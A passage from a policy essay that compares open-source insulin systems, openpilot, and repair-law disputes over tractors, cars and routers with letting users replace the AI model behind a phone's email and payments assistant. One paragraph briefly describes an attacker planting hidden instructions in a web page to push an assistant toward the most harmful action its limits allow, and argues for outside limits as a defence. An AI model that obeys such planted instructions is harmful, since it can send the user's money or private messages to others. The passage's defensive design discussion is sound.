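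The company's founder, George Hotz, originally planned to sell a finished product, the comma one, for certain Hondas. On 27 October 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, sent him 15 questions about it. In the letter, reproduced in The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016), NHTSA expressed concern that the device "would put the safety of your customers and other road users at risk". NHTSA did not ban the device. It strongly encouraged Hotz to delay sales until he could ensure that the product was safe, and threatened fines of up to $21,000 a day if he did not answer by 10 November, according to Electrek.

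Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day. He complained that the agency had opened "with threats" and said he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers (Engadget, *Geohot cancels his self-driving add-on amid legal scrutiny*, 2016). The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* treats this as a misunderstanding, because NHTSA wanted the same evidence of safety it expects from the rest of the industry. A month later comma.ai published the software for anyone to use, without providing the answers NHTSA had asked for. It later sold the hardware and left buyers to install openpilot themselves.

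In 2020 Consumer Reports, an independent American product-testing organisation, ranked openpilot above every carmaker's system it had tested, including Tesla's Autopilot, partly because openpilot monitored the driver's attention well. The carmakers' systems have changed a lot since then.

US authorities do not appear to have announced a recall of openpilot or an investigation of a crash that involved it, but this is weak evidence that it is safe. NTSB (2026), a report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, criticises the lack of any federal requirement for cars to record data about partial automation, and says that manufacturers often don't learn of crashes in which partial automation was active. A small company whose users modify its software can easily miss such crashes too.

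### Limits outside the replaced software

Both communities assumed that their algorithm would sometimes be wrong, so they put limits on it elsewhere. The OpenAPS reference design describes three of them for the original algorithm:

1. **It cannot give a single large dose.** Pumps limit the size of such doses but generally not how often they give them, so a program that repeated the command by mistake could kill its user. The algorithm may only change the background rate. If it repeats that command, the new rate simply lasts a little longer.
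2. **The pump has its own maximum rate.** It ignores any command to exceed it. The software sets a lower limit where necessary, at no more than three times the highest scheduled rate of the day or four times the current one. In the example above, if the normal rate is always one unit an hour, the program could request 2.5 units but never more than three.
3. **Every change expires.** If the phone's battery dies or the sensor stops working, the pump soon returns to the rate that the patient and doctor had already chosen.

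The designers set these limits so that a patient could counteract even the worst malfunction by eating something sugary. This protection weakened somewhat when a newer version of the software began giving many small doses at mealtimes. That version depends on checks inside the software, such as confirming how much insulin the pump has left and giving no more than a third of the estimated requirement at once. New AndroidAPS users must complete a series of objectives before they can turn this feature on.

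In openpilot, a separate chip called the panda sits between the neural network and the car. It lets steering commands through only while cruise control is on, and stops them when the driver brakes. It also limits how sharply the car can turn, so that moving one metre sideways takes at least 0.9 seconds of maximum steering, according to comma.ai's *Safety* page. The company's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* concludes that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network", and invites users to experiment with the model as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

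That conclusion is too strong. An ordinary car in an American motorway lane has a little under a metre of space on each side, so a driver has less than a second to correct a bad turn before the car leaves its lane. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that people need a fraction of a second to react at best, and far longer when they must first work out what is happening.

The limits also don't help when the software fails to act. comma.ai warns on its *Limitations* page that openpilot may not steer around stopped vehicles or pedestrians. Carmakers' systems have the same weakness. In one crash the NTSB investigated, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before a Ford in hands-free mode hit stationary cars, killing two people in those cars.

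Users can also change the panda's code, which is open source. comma.ai bans modified versions that weaken the protections, and the people who use them, from its servers. sunnypilot, a modified version of openpilot, enforces the same policy, according to its *Prohibited Safety Modifications*. A ban does not stop someone who can do without the servers, so the firmest limits are those in the car's own steering unit, which the carmaker built and most users never modify.

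### When the car rejects unsigned messages

A growing number of newer cars block openpilot. In older cars, the steering unit acts on any correctly formatted message on the car's internal network. Under a standard called SecOC, the sender adds a short code calculated from the message and a secret key. The steering unit repeats the calculation with the same key and ignores the message if the codes don't match. openpilot doesn't have the key, so it cannot steer these cars.

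Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys From A 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) explains that the SecOC standard is meant to keep out both car thieves and unapproved accessories. Stopping thieves is a good reason to have it, since some have stolen cars by sending false messages over the car's internal network, but it also shuts out the owner. Two researchers extracted the key from one Toyota, and volunteers have found ways into some other models. For certain newer cars, they alter the steering unit's software, which can make the unit difficult to repair.

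This lockout may therefore make substitution more dangerous for the people who persist, because some of them now modify the steering unit, whereas before they sent ordinary lane-keeping commands to a unit with its limits intact. A petition, *Urge Toyota to Support OpenPilot Integration*, suggests a better arrangement, in which each customer gets a unique key for lane-keeping messages. Thieves could not use one owner's key on another car, and the steering unit would still reject extreme commands. Toyota would have to protect the keys and verify who owns each car, a manageable burden for a company that already sells connected services.

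Insulin users face similar pressure. O'Donnell and Quigley report that device makers are restricting access to data, citing cybersecurity, and that volunteers may eventually be unable to keep up. Repair laws may help owners with some of these locks, but neither the insulin users nor the car owners were making repairs.

### What an email and payments assistant has

| What made substitution tolerable | Insulin | openpilot | An assistant for email and payments |
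|---|---|---|---|
| Limits outside the algorithm | The pump's maximum rate, and changes that expire | The panda and the steering unit | Good for payments, partial for messages |
| An expert community | Patients who depend on their own code, and some clinics | Developers who ban unsafe versions | Many users, but often little review of add-ons |
| Visible failure | A new reading every few minutes | The driver sees and feels the car drift | Payments show up on a statement, but leaks may never come to light |
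| A path to approval | FDA clearance | No approval process for this kind of add-on in the US | Android certificates in the EU from 2027 |

Payments fit the insulin model best. A bank or phone could refuse transfers above €50 a day, or to anyone the user has not approved, even if the model attempts them. Messages are harder to restrict because a breach of confidence has no quantity that a simple device can cap, as insulin and steering do. The phone could limit the assistant to texting the sister and changing one appointment, but a cap on the number of texts would not prevent one of them from revealing something the user wanted to keep from her.

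A faulty sensor produces errors more or less at random, but an attacker who plants hidden instructions in a web page will look for the most harmful action the assistant's limits allow. Those limits therefore need to be tight enough that the user could accept the worst permitted outcome, even if it happened every day.

An assistant is easier to make safe than a car in one respect, because it can usually do nothing and leave things such as a dentist appointment unchanged, whereas a car that does nothing can hit a stopped vehicle. The phone can therefore block any doubtful action and wait for the user. It could also hold outgoing messages for a few minutes to give the user time to notice a mistake, much as a temporary insulin rate limits how long an error lasts.

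The insulin community's experience also shows how much work careful review takes. Users of iAPS, another open-source system, worried that its lead developer was releasing updates without enough testing. About 50 volunteers used part of its code to start a rival project, Trio, with stricter review. Their freedom to replace the supplier improved safety. But O'Donnell and Quigley describe unpaid maintainers who have burned out or left for jobs in industry. People who write insulin software often use it on themselves or their children, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than developers of email add-ons have.

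### Who takes the risk

Home-built insulin systems mostly endanger the person who chose them, which makes the FDA's tolerance easier to defend. But 236 of the 558 participants in the Loop study were under 14, so their parents had probably made the decision. A car puts strangers at risk, and in the Ford crash the person using the automation had only minor injuries. An assistant is somewhere between the two, because it can lose its owner's money but can also expose the sister's messages or send malicious links to everyone in the address book. That is a reason to limit what it can send more strictly than what it can read aloud to its owner.

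The people in these studies are also unusual. Among Loop participants who gave the information, 70 percent had a household income of at least $100,000, and 86 percent had a university degree or a parent with one. Their blood sugar was already well controlled on average. Hejla and colleagues call their own patients "tech-savvy". Good results in such groups are weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the same freedom through a phone's settings page.

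CREATE is more reassuring on this point because it assigned the open-source system at random, although all the participants had volunteered. Those assigned to it used a system that the researchers had chosen, and did well with it. In British Columbia, a clinic built the open-source systems and supported the families who used them. Neither group had to assemble the software alone, so this evidence better supports letting patients use an independent algorithm that specialists maintain than expecting each patient to build one.

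## Repair law and locked software in tractors, cars and routers

The insulin users and openpilot drivers got around the manufacturers on their own. Farmers, car owners and repair shops have instead asked governments to make manufacturers give them the access they need for repairs, with some success. But most of what they won lets people make repairs with the manufacturer's software, not replace it. Routers are a closer match for AI models, because users replaced all of the router's firmware and the regulator worried about harm to other people.

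### How manufacturers lock software

Manufacturers can sign each version of a program with a secret key to stop owners from changing it. The product checks the signature with a matching public key when it starts, and does not run the program if someone has altered it. Manufacturers can also encrypt the program to keep owners from reading it.

*Parts pairing* ties a component to one machine. A phone may store the serial number of its screen. When a repairer fits another screen, even a genuine one from an identical phone, the phone may disable a feature or display a warning until the manufacturer's software approves the new part. Manufacturers can also withhold diagnostic tools. A modern tractor reports faults as electronic codes, and a farmer without the tools to clear them may be unable to restart the tractor even after fixing the fault.

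US copyright law makes it risky to break these locks. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, mainly to protect films and music from piracy. Section 1201 of the act forbids people from bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The software in a tractor is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to a farmer who never copies anything. The law also bans selling tools designed to break such locks.

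Every three years, people can ask the US Copyright Office for exemptions from the ban on bypassing software locks by showing that it interferes with lawful uses. The head of the office makes recommendations and the Librarian of Congress decides. The current exemptions date from October 2024, and what they allow owners to do depends on the product.

| Product | Why an owner may break the lock |
|---|---|
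| Cars and tractors | Diagnosis, repair or lawful modification |
| Consumer and medical devices | Diagnosis, maintenance or repair, but not modification |
| Phones, smart TVs and voice assistant devices | To run other lawfully obtained apps, or to remove software |
| Routers | To run other lawfully obtained apps |

An Echo owner can therefore probably break the speaker's software lock legally to install a local assistant. But Amazon does not have to help, and nobody may sell the owner a tool to do it, because the exemptions do not lift the ban on such tools. Each exemption also lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it. Manufacturers have challenged some exemptions in court. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that two industry groups tried to make the Library of Congress revise its rules on medical devices, but a federal appeals court ruled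 against them.

In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected a proposed exemption that would have protected researchers who bypass a company's controls to test hosted generative AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office agreed that such research is important, but it concluded that section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act was not the cause of the problems the researchers described. The models run on the companies' servers, and a company can close a researcher's account under its terms of service regardless of what copyright law permits.

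### The John Deere dispute

Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, first agreed voluntarily to give owners and independent repair shops access to its manuals and diagnostic tools on fair and reasonable terms. It made the commitment in a January 2023 memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation. In return, the federation agreed not to support repair laws that went further. The memorandum did not let owners override safety features, disable emissions controls or change an engine's power.

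In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, and several states sued Deere. They alleged that Deere still gave only its dealers the one software tool that can perform every electronic repair, and that this caused delays and higher bills for farmers. Deere called the suit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it does not provide them directly (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*).

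The judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025 (Arnold & Porter, *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape*, 2026). A month later Deere began selling owners a new digital repair tool for $195 per machine per year. In April 2026 it agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action by farmers.

Deere settled with the FTC and five states on 8 July 2026. According to the FTC, Deere must offer farmers and independent shops repair resources equivalent to those its dealers have, on "fair and reasonable terms", for ten years. These include software that clears fault codes, pairs new electronic parts and restarts a machine after an emissions fault has shut it down. Deere must also tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

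The order has legal force only once a judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. Lipton (2026) reports in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* that advocates welcomed the terms, but that the deal raised questions about why the government had not gone to trial. The FTC's chairman preferred quick, concrete relief to long litigation, according to *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, a memo from the law firm Paul Weiss. Farmers need the tools now, but without a trial, no court decided whether withholding repair software breaks competition law, so other manufacturers have no ruling to follow.

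Like OpenAI's sudden removal of GPT-4o, the dispute shows the risk of relying on voluntary promises. It also shows why the timing of access matters. Deere doesn't have to share a new repair tool until more than half of its US dealers have it, which gives dealers a head start. The Android order is stricter because it requires Google to give rivals new functions at the same time as Gemini gets them.

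None of the settlement terms the FTC lists would let a farmer run different software on the tractor. The settlement covers "reprogramming", but in a repair this normally means loading Deere's own program onto a replacement part.

### Remote access to cars in Massachusetts

Massachusetts has required carmakers to share diagnostic information with independent mechanics since 2012. The law largely left out *telematics*, the data that cars send to their makers over the mobile network. A car with telematics can detect a fault and direct its owner to a dealer, while the owner's usual mechanic doesn't learn of the fault until the owner brings the car in.

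In November 2020 three-quarters of the state's voters approved a law to change this. Bigelow (2026) summarises its two main requirements in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*. Access to a car's diagnostic system may not depend on the manufacturer's authorisation, and cars with telematics need an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform" that owners and independent shops can use directly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, sued within weeks, arguing that no such platform existed and that federal safety law overrides the state's.

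NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, at first agreed with the industry. In June 2023 it told carmakers that the Massachusetts law conflicted with federal law and was therefore invalid, according to the law firm Seyfarth. NHTSA feared that attackers could use open remote access to control steering or brakes, possibly in many cars at once.

Two months later NHTSA accepted a compromise under which carmakers could comply by letting mechanics connect through a short-range wireless link such as Bluetooth. An attacker would then have to get near each car instead of reaching thousands over the internet. Mechanics would still get the data, but they could not diagnose a car remotely.

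Phone makers could use the same idea by requiring anyone who installs a new assistant to hold the phone and enter its passcode. This would stop a criminal from remotely installing one on thousands of phones, but it wouldn't stop an abusive partner who knows the passcode.

The lawsuit continued after the compromise until a federal judge dismissed it in February 2025. WBUR (2025) quotes the alliance's warning that the decision would "introduce potential security risks". Secure Repairs, a campaign group, reports in its *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law* that a security expert had testified that carmakers were fully capable of building the platform.

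The alliance appealed. The state argued that a carmaker could comply by switching telematics off, and two had already done this in Massachusetts. At a hearing in February 2026, one appeals judge was "troubled" by that solution, Bigelow reports. The court urged the two sides to mediate, but the state's attorney general refused. The court had still not ruled in late August, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026).

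Switching telematics off avoids the duty in the same way as Apple's decision to keep Siri AI off European iPhones, but it may do more serious harm, since telematics can call for help after a crash.

Maine voters approved a similar law on wireless access in 2023, and carmakers there have until September 2027 to provide the platform. But in Congress, a House committee removed wireless access from a national repair bill in May 2026. The remaining text would require carmakers to give independent shops the same diagnostic information as dealers, which carmakers have already agreed to do voluntarily.

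Even where independent shops have a right to diagnostic software, they often find it expensive and slow to use. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026), a survey of independent mechanics across the US, found that 88 percent had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the necessary software. About one repair in five needed software from the manufacturer, and for each of those, mechanics spent an estimated 1.25 hours buying and downloading it, logging in and waiting. All three authors campaign for repair laws, and Wiens runs iFixit, which sells parts and tools, so an independent survey would be more convincing. A phone maker could similarly discourage rival assistants by making access expensive and slow. The Android order's rules on cost and deadlines guard against this.

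### Routers and weather radar

A home router is a small computer. Its built-in program, called *firmware*, directs internet traffic, blocks intruders and controls the Wi-Fi radio. Since the early 2000s, volunteers have written replacements such as OpenWrt and DD-WRT, which add features and can keep a router secure after its manufacturer stops updating it. Installing one is like replacing an assistant's model and harness together.

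The weather radar that airports use to detect dangerous winds shares part of the 5 GHz band with Wi-Fi. Routers that use those channels must check for radar and move to another channel if they detect it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the US, found that some users had illegally modified their devices to skip this check, a major cause of interference. In 2014 it ordered manufacturers to secure the software in 5 GHz devices so that nobody could make the radio exceed its approved limits, but it let them choose how to do so (Federal Register, 2014).

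The rule concerned only the radio, but the FCC's guidance suggested a wider ban. In *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* (March 2015), the FCC asked manufacturers how they prevented "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". In many routers a single chip runs the radio and everything else, so the easiest way to comply was to block all third-party firmware.

When the FCC proposed similar requirements for more kinds of devices, it received thousands of objections, more than 1,000 of them through a website relaunched by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Ronan's *FCC update re* (2015) reproduces the reply from Julius Knapp, the FCC's chief engineer, who wrote that the agency had never meant to ban open-source firmware. He also released new guidance that covered only changes that would break the radio rules. By then TP-Link, a large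 router manufacturer, had begun to lock its products. The rule had not forced it to do this, since Linksys and Asus continued to support outside firmware.

In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay a $200,000 fine for a different violation. Some of its routers had a user setting that raised their power above the approved level on certain channels, according to Benton's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. The FCC also used the settlement to address the firmware problem.

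According to the FCC's statement, quoted in Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers*, TP-Link committed only "to investigate security solutions" that would permit outside firmware on certain routers while still protecting the radio settings. Some reports overstated the settlement as an order to allow such firmware. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty* (2016) adds that no FCC rule required routers to accept outside firmware, so other manufacturers could still refuse it.

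A manufacturer can do what the settlement describes by locking only the radio chip's own low-level program, which can enforce the limits on frequency and power. The owner can then replace everything else, such as the firewall and the settings page. If the new firmware requests too much power, the radio chip's program blocks the request. openpilot's panda chip limits steering commands in much the same way.

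EFF objected that owners can never fully control a router whose radio runs on closed code. That is true, but it seems a small loss compared with a ban on all outside firmware. TP-Link then announced that outside developers would have to show that their firmware could not change the radio's frequency or power. This requirement is harder to defend because it puts the burden of proof on volunteers, when TP-Link is much better placed to build a radio that ignores improper commands from any firmware.

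A router can meet the radio rules and still let its owner replace the firmware. The OpenWrt project's own router, launched in late 2024, allows this and passed the FCC's compliance tests.

Replaceable firmware may soon become more valuable. In March 2026 the FCC stopped approving new models of foreign-made consumer routers because of national security concerns, according to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026). The FCC is letting manufacturers update already approved models until at least January 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers*. If that permission lapses, people with an unlocked router could still install security fixes written by volunteers.

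### Bans on parts pairing and the EU repair directive

Oregon passed the first US ban on parts pairing in March 2024, and Colorado and Washington followed. Under Oregon's law, manufacturers of covered devices may not use pairing to stop a replacement part from working, reduce the device's performance or display misleading warnings. The ban applies to devices made from 2025 onwards, but not to cars, medical devices or games consoles.

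Apple had opposed Oregon's ban, arguing that an unapproved fingerprint or face sensor could put the owner's data at risk. About two weeks after the governor signed it, Apple announced that repairers would be able to fix recent iPhones with genuine parts from other iPhones, eventually including those sensors. The timing suggests that the law had some influence, although Apple said it had been working on the change for two years. Apple also began to restrict parts from phones reported lost or stolen, so it could evidently deter theft without rejecting every used part.

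There is little other evidence that US repair laws have changed what manufacturers do. Arnold & Porter lists six states where laws covering consumer electronics and other products were in force by January 2026. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (September 2026) reported no enforcement in any state before that case.

The EU's repair directive has applied since 31 July 2026. Manufacturers of certain products, including phones, washing machines and fridges, must repair them for free or at a reasonable price even after the legal guarantee ends. They may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repairs unless they have legitimate and objective reasons, such as protecting intellectual property. They also may not stop independent repairers from using second-hand or 3D-printed parts that meet safety and other legal requirements.

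Four months is too short to tell whether the directive has made repairs cheaper or more common. Manufacturers will probably test how much they can justify as "legitimate and objective", as gatekeepers have tested the meaning of "integrity" under the Digital Markets Act.

### How far the repair analogy goes

The repair disputes help in judging manufacturers' claims that safety requires a lock. The FCC wanted to protect only the radio settings on routers, but TP-Link blocked all outside firmware. A broad lock is cheaper to design and keeps customers dependent on the manufacturer, so manufacturers have reason to lock more than safety requires. Regulators should therefore ask which component could cause the harm, and whether the manufacturer could lock only that component. In a phone, this might mean protecting the function that sends messages and leaving the owner free to choose the model that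 writes them.

The table compares the remedies by whether they let owners run different software.

| Remedy | What owners or repairers gain | Does it let them run different software? |
|---|---|---|
| Deere settlement | The repair tools that dealers have | No |
| Massachusetts data law | Direct access to a car's data for repairs | No |
| Oregon's pairing ban | Replacement parts that work | No |
| EU repair directive | Repairs at a reasonable price and fewer obstacles to independent ones | No |
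| TP-Link settlement | A commitment to look for safe ways to allow outside firmware | Possibly, except for the radio |

Most of these remedies do not extend to installing different software, because a repair returns a product to working order, while different software changes what it does. The section 1201 exemption for consumer devices defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications. An assistant that recommends a sponsor's dental clinic may be working as its vendor specified, so a right to repair would not help a user who wants a different assistant. Such a right might help after a bad update, if it let the owner reinstall the previous version of an on-device model.

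A repair is also easier to test than a substitute model. A mechanic can compare a repaired brake with the manufacturer's specification, but a substitute model has no equivalent specification, since two good models may answer the same question differently. A regulator would have to define what the substitute must not do, as the FCC does for radios. That is much harder for an assistant, because its messages have no measurable limit like the one on a radio's power.

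The analogy also weakens when the software runs on someone else's computer. A farmer owns the tractor, and a router's owner can keep a copy of its firmware. With a cloud assistant, the vendor owns both the model and the servers, so the user has no copy to unlock or modify. For the same reason, an exemption from section 1201 would have done little to help AI researchers.

A right to substitute another assistant could cover the phone that gives an assistant access to users' messages, though it could not reasonably let users change the model on OpenAI's servers. It could also cover users' own files and saved preferences, which a new assistant would need.

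The buyer of an Amazon Echo owns a speaker and microphones that could work with a local assistant, but Amazon runs the servers the device currently depends on. A law could require Amazon to unlock the speaker, especially if it withdraws a feature or stops supporting the device. The owner would then need replacement software that works on the Echo's hardware, and probably a computer at home to run the model.
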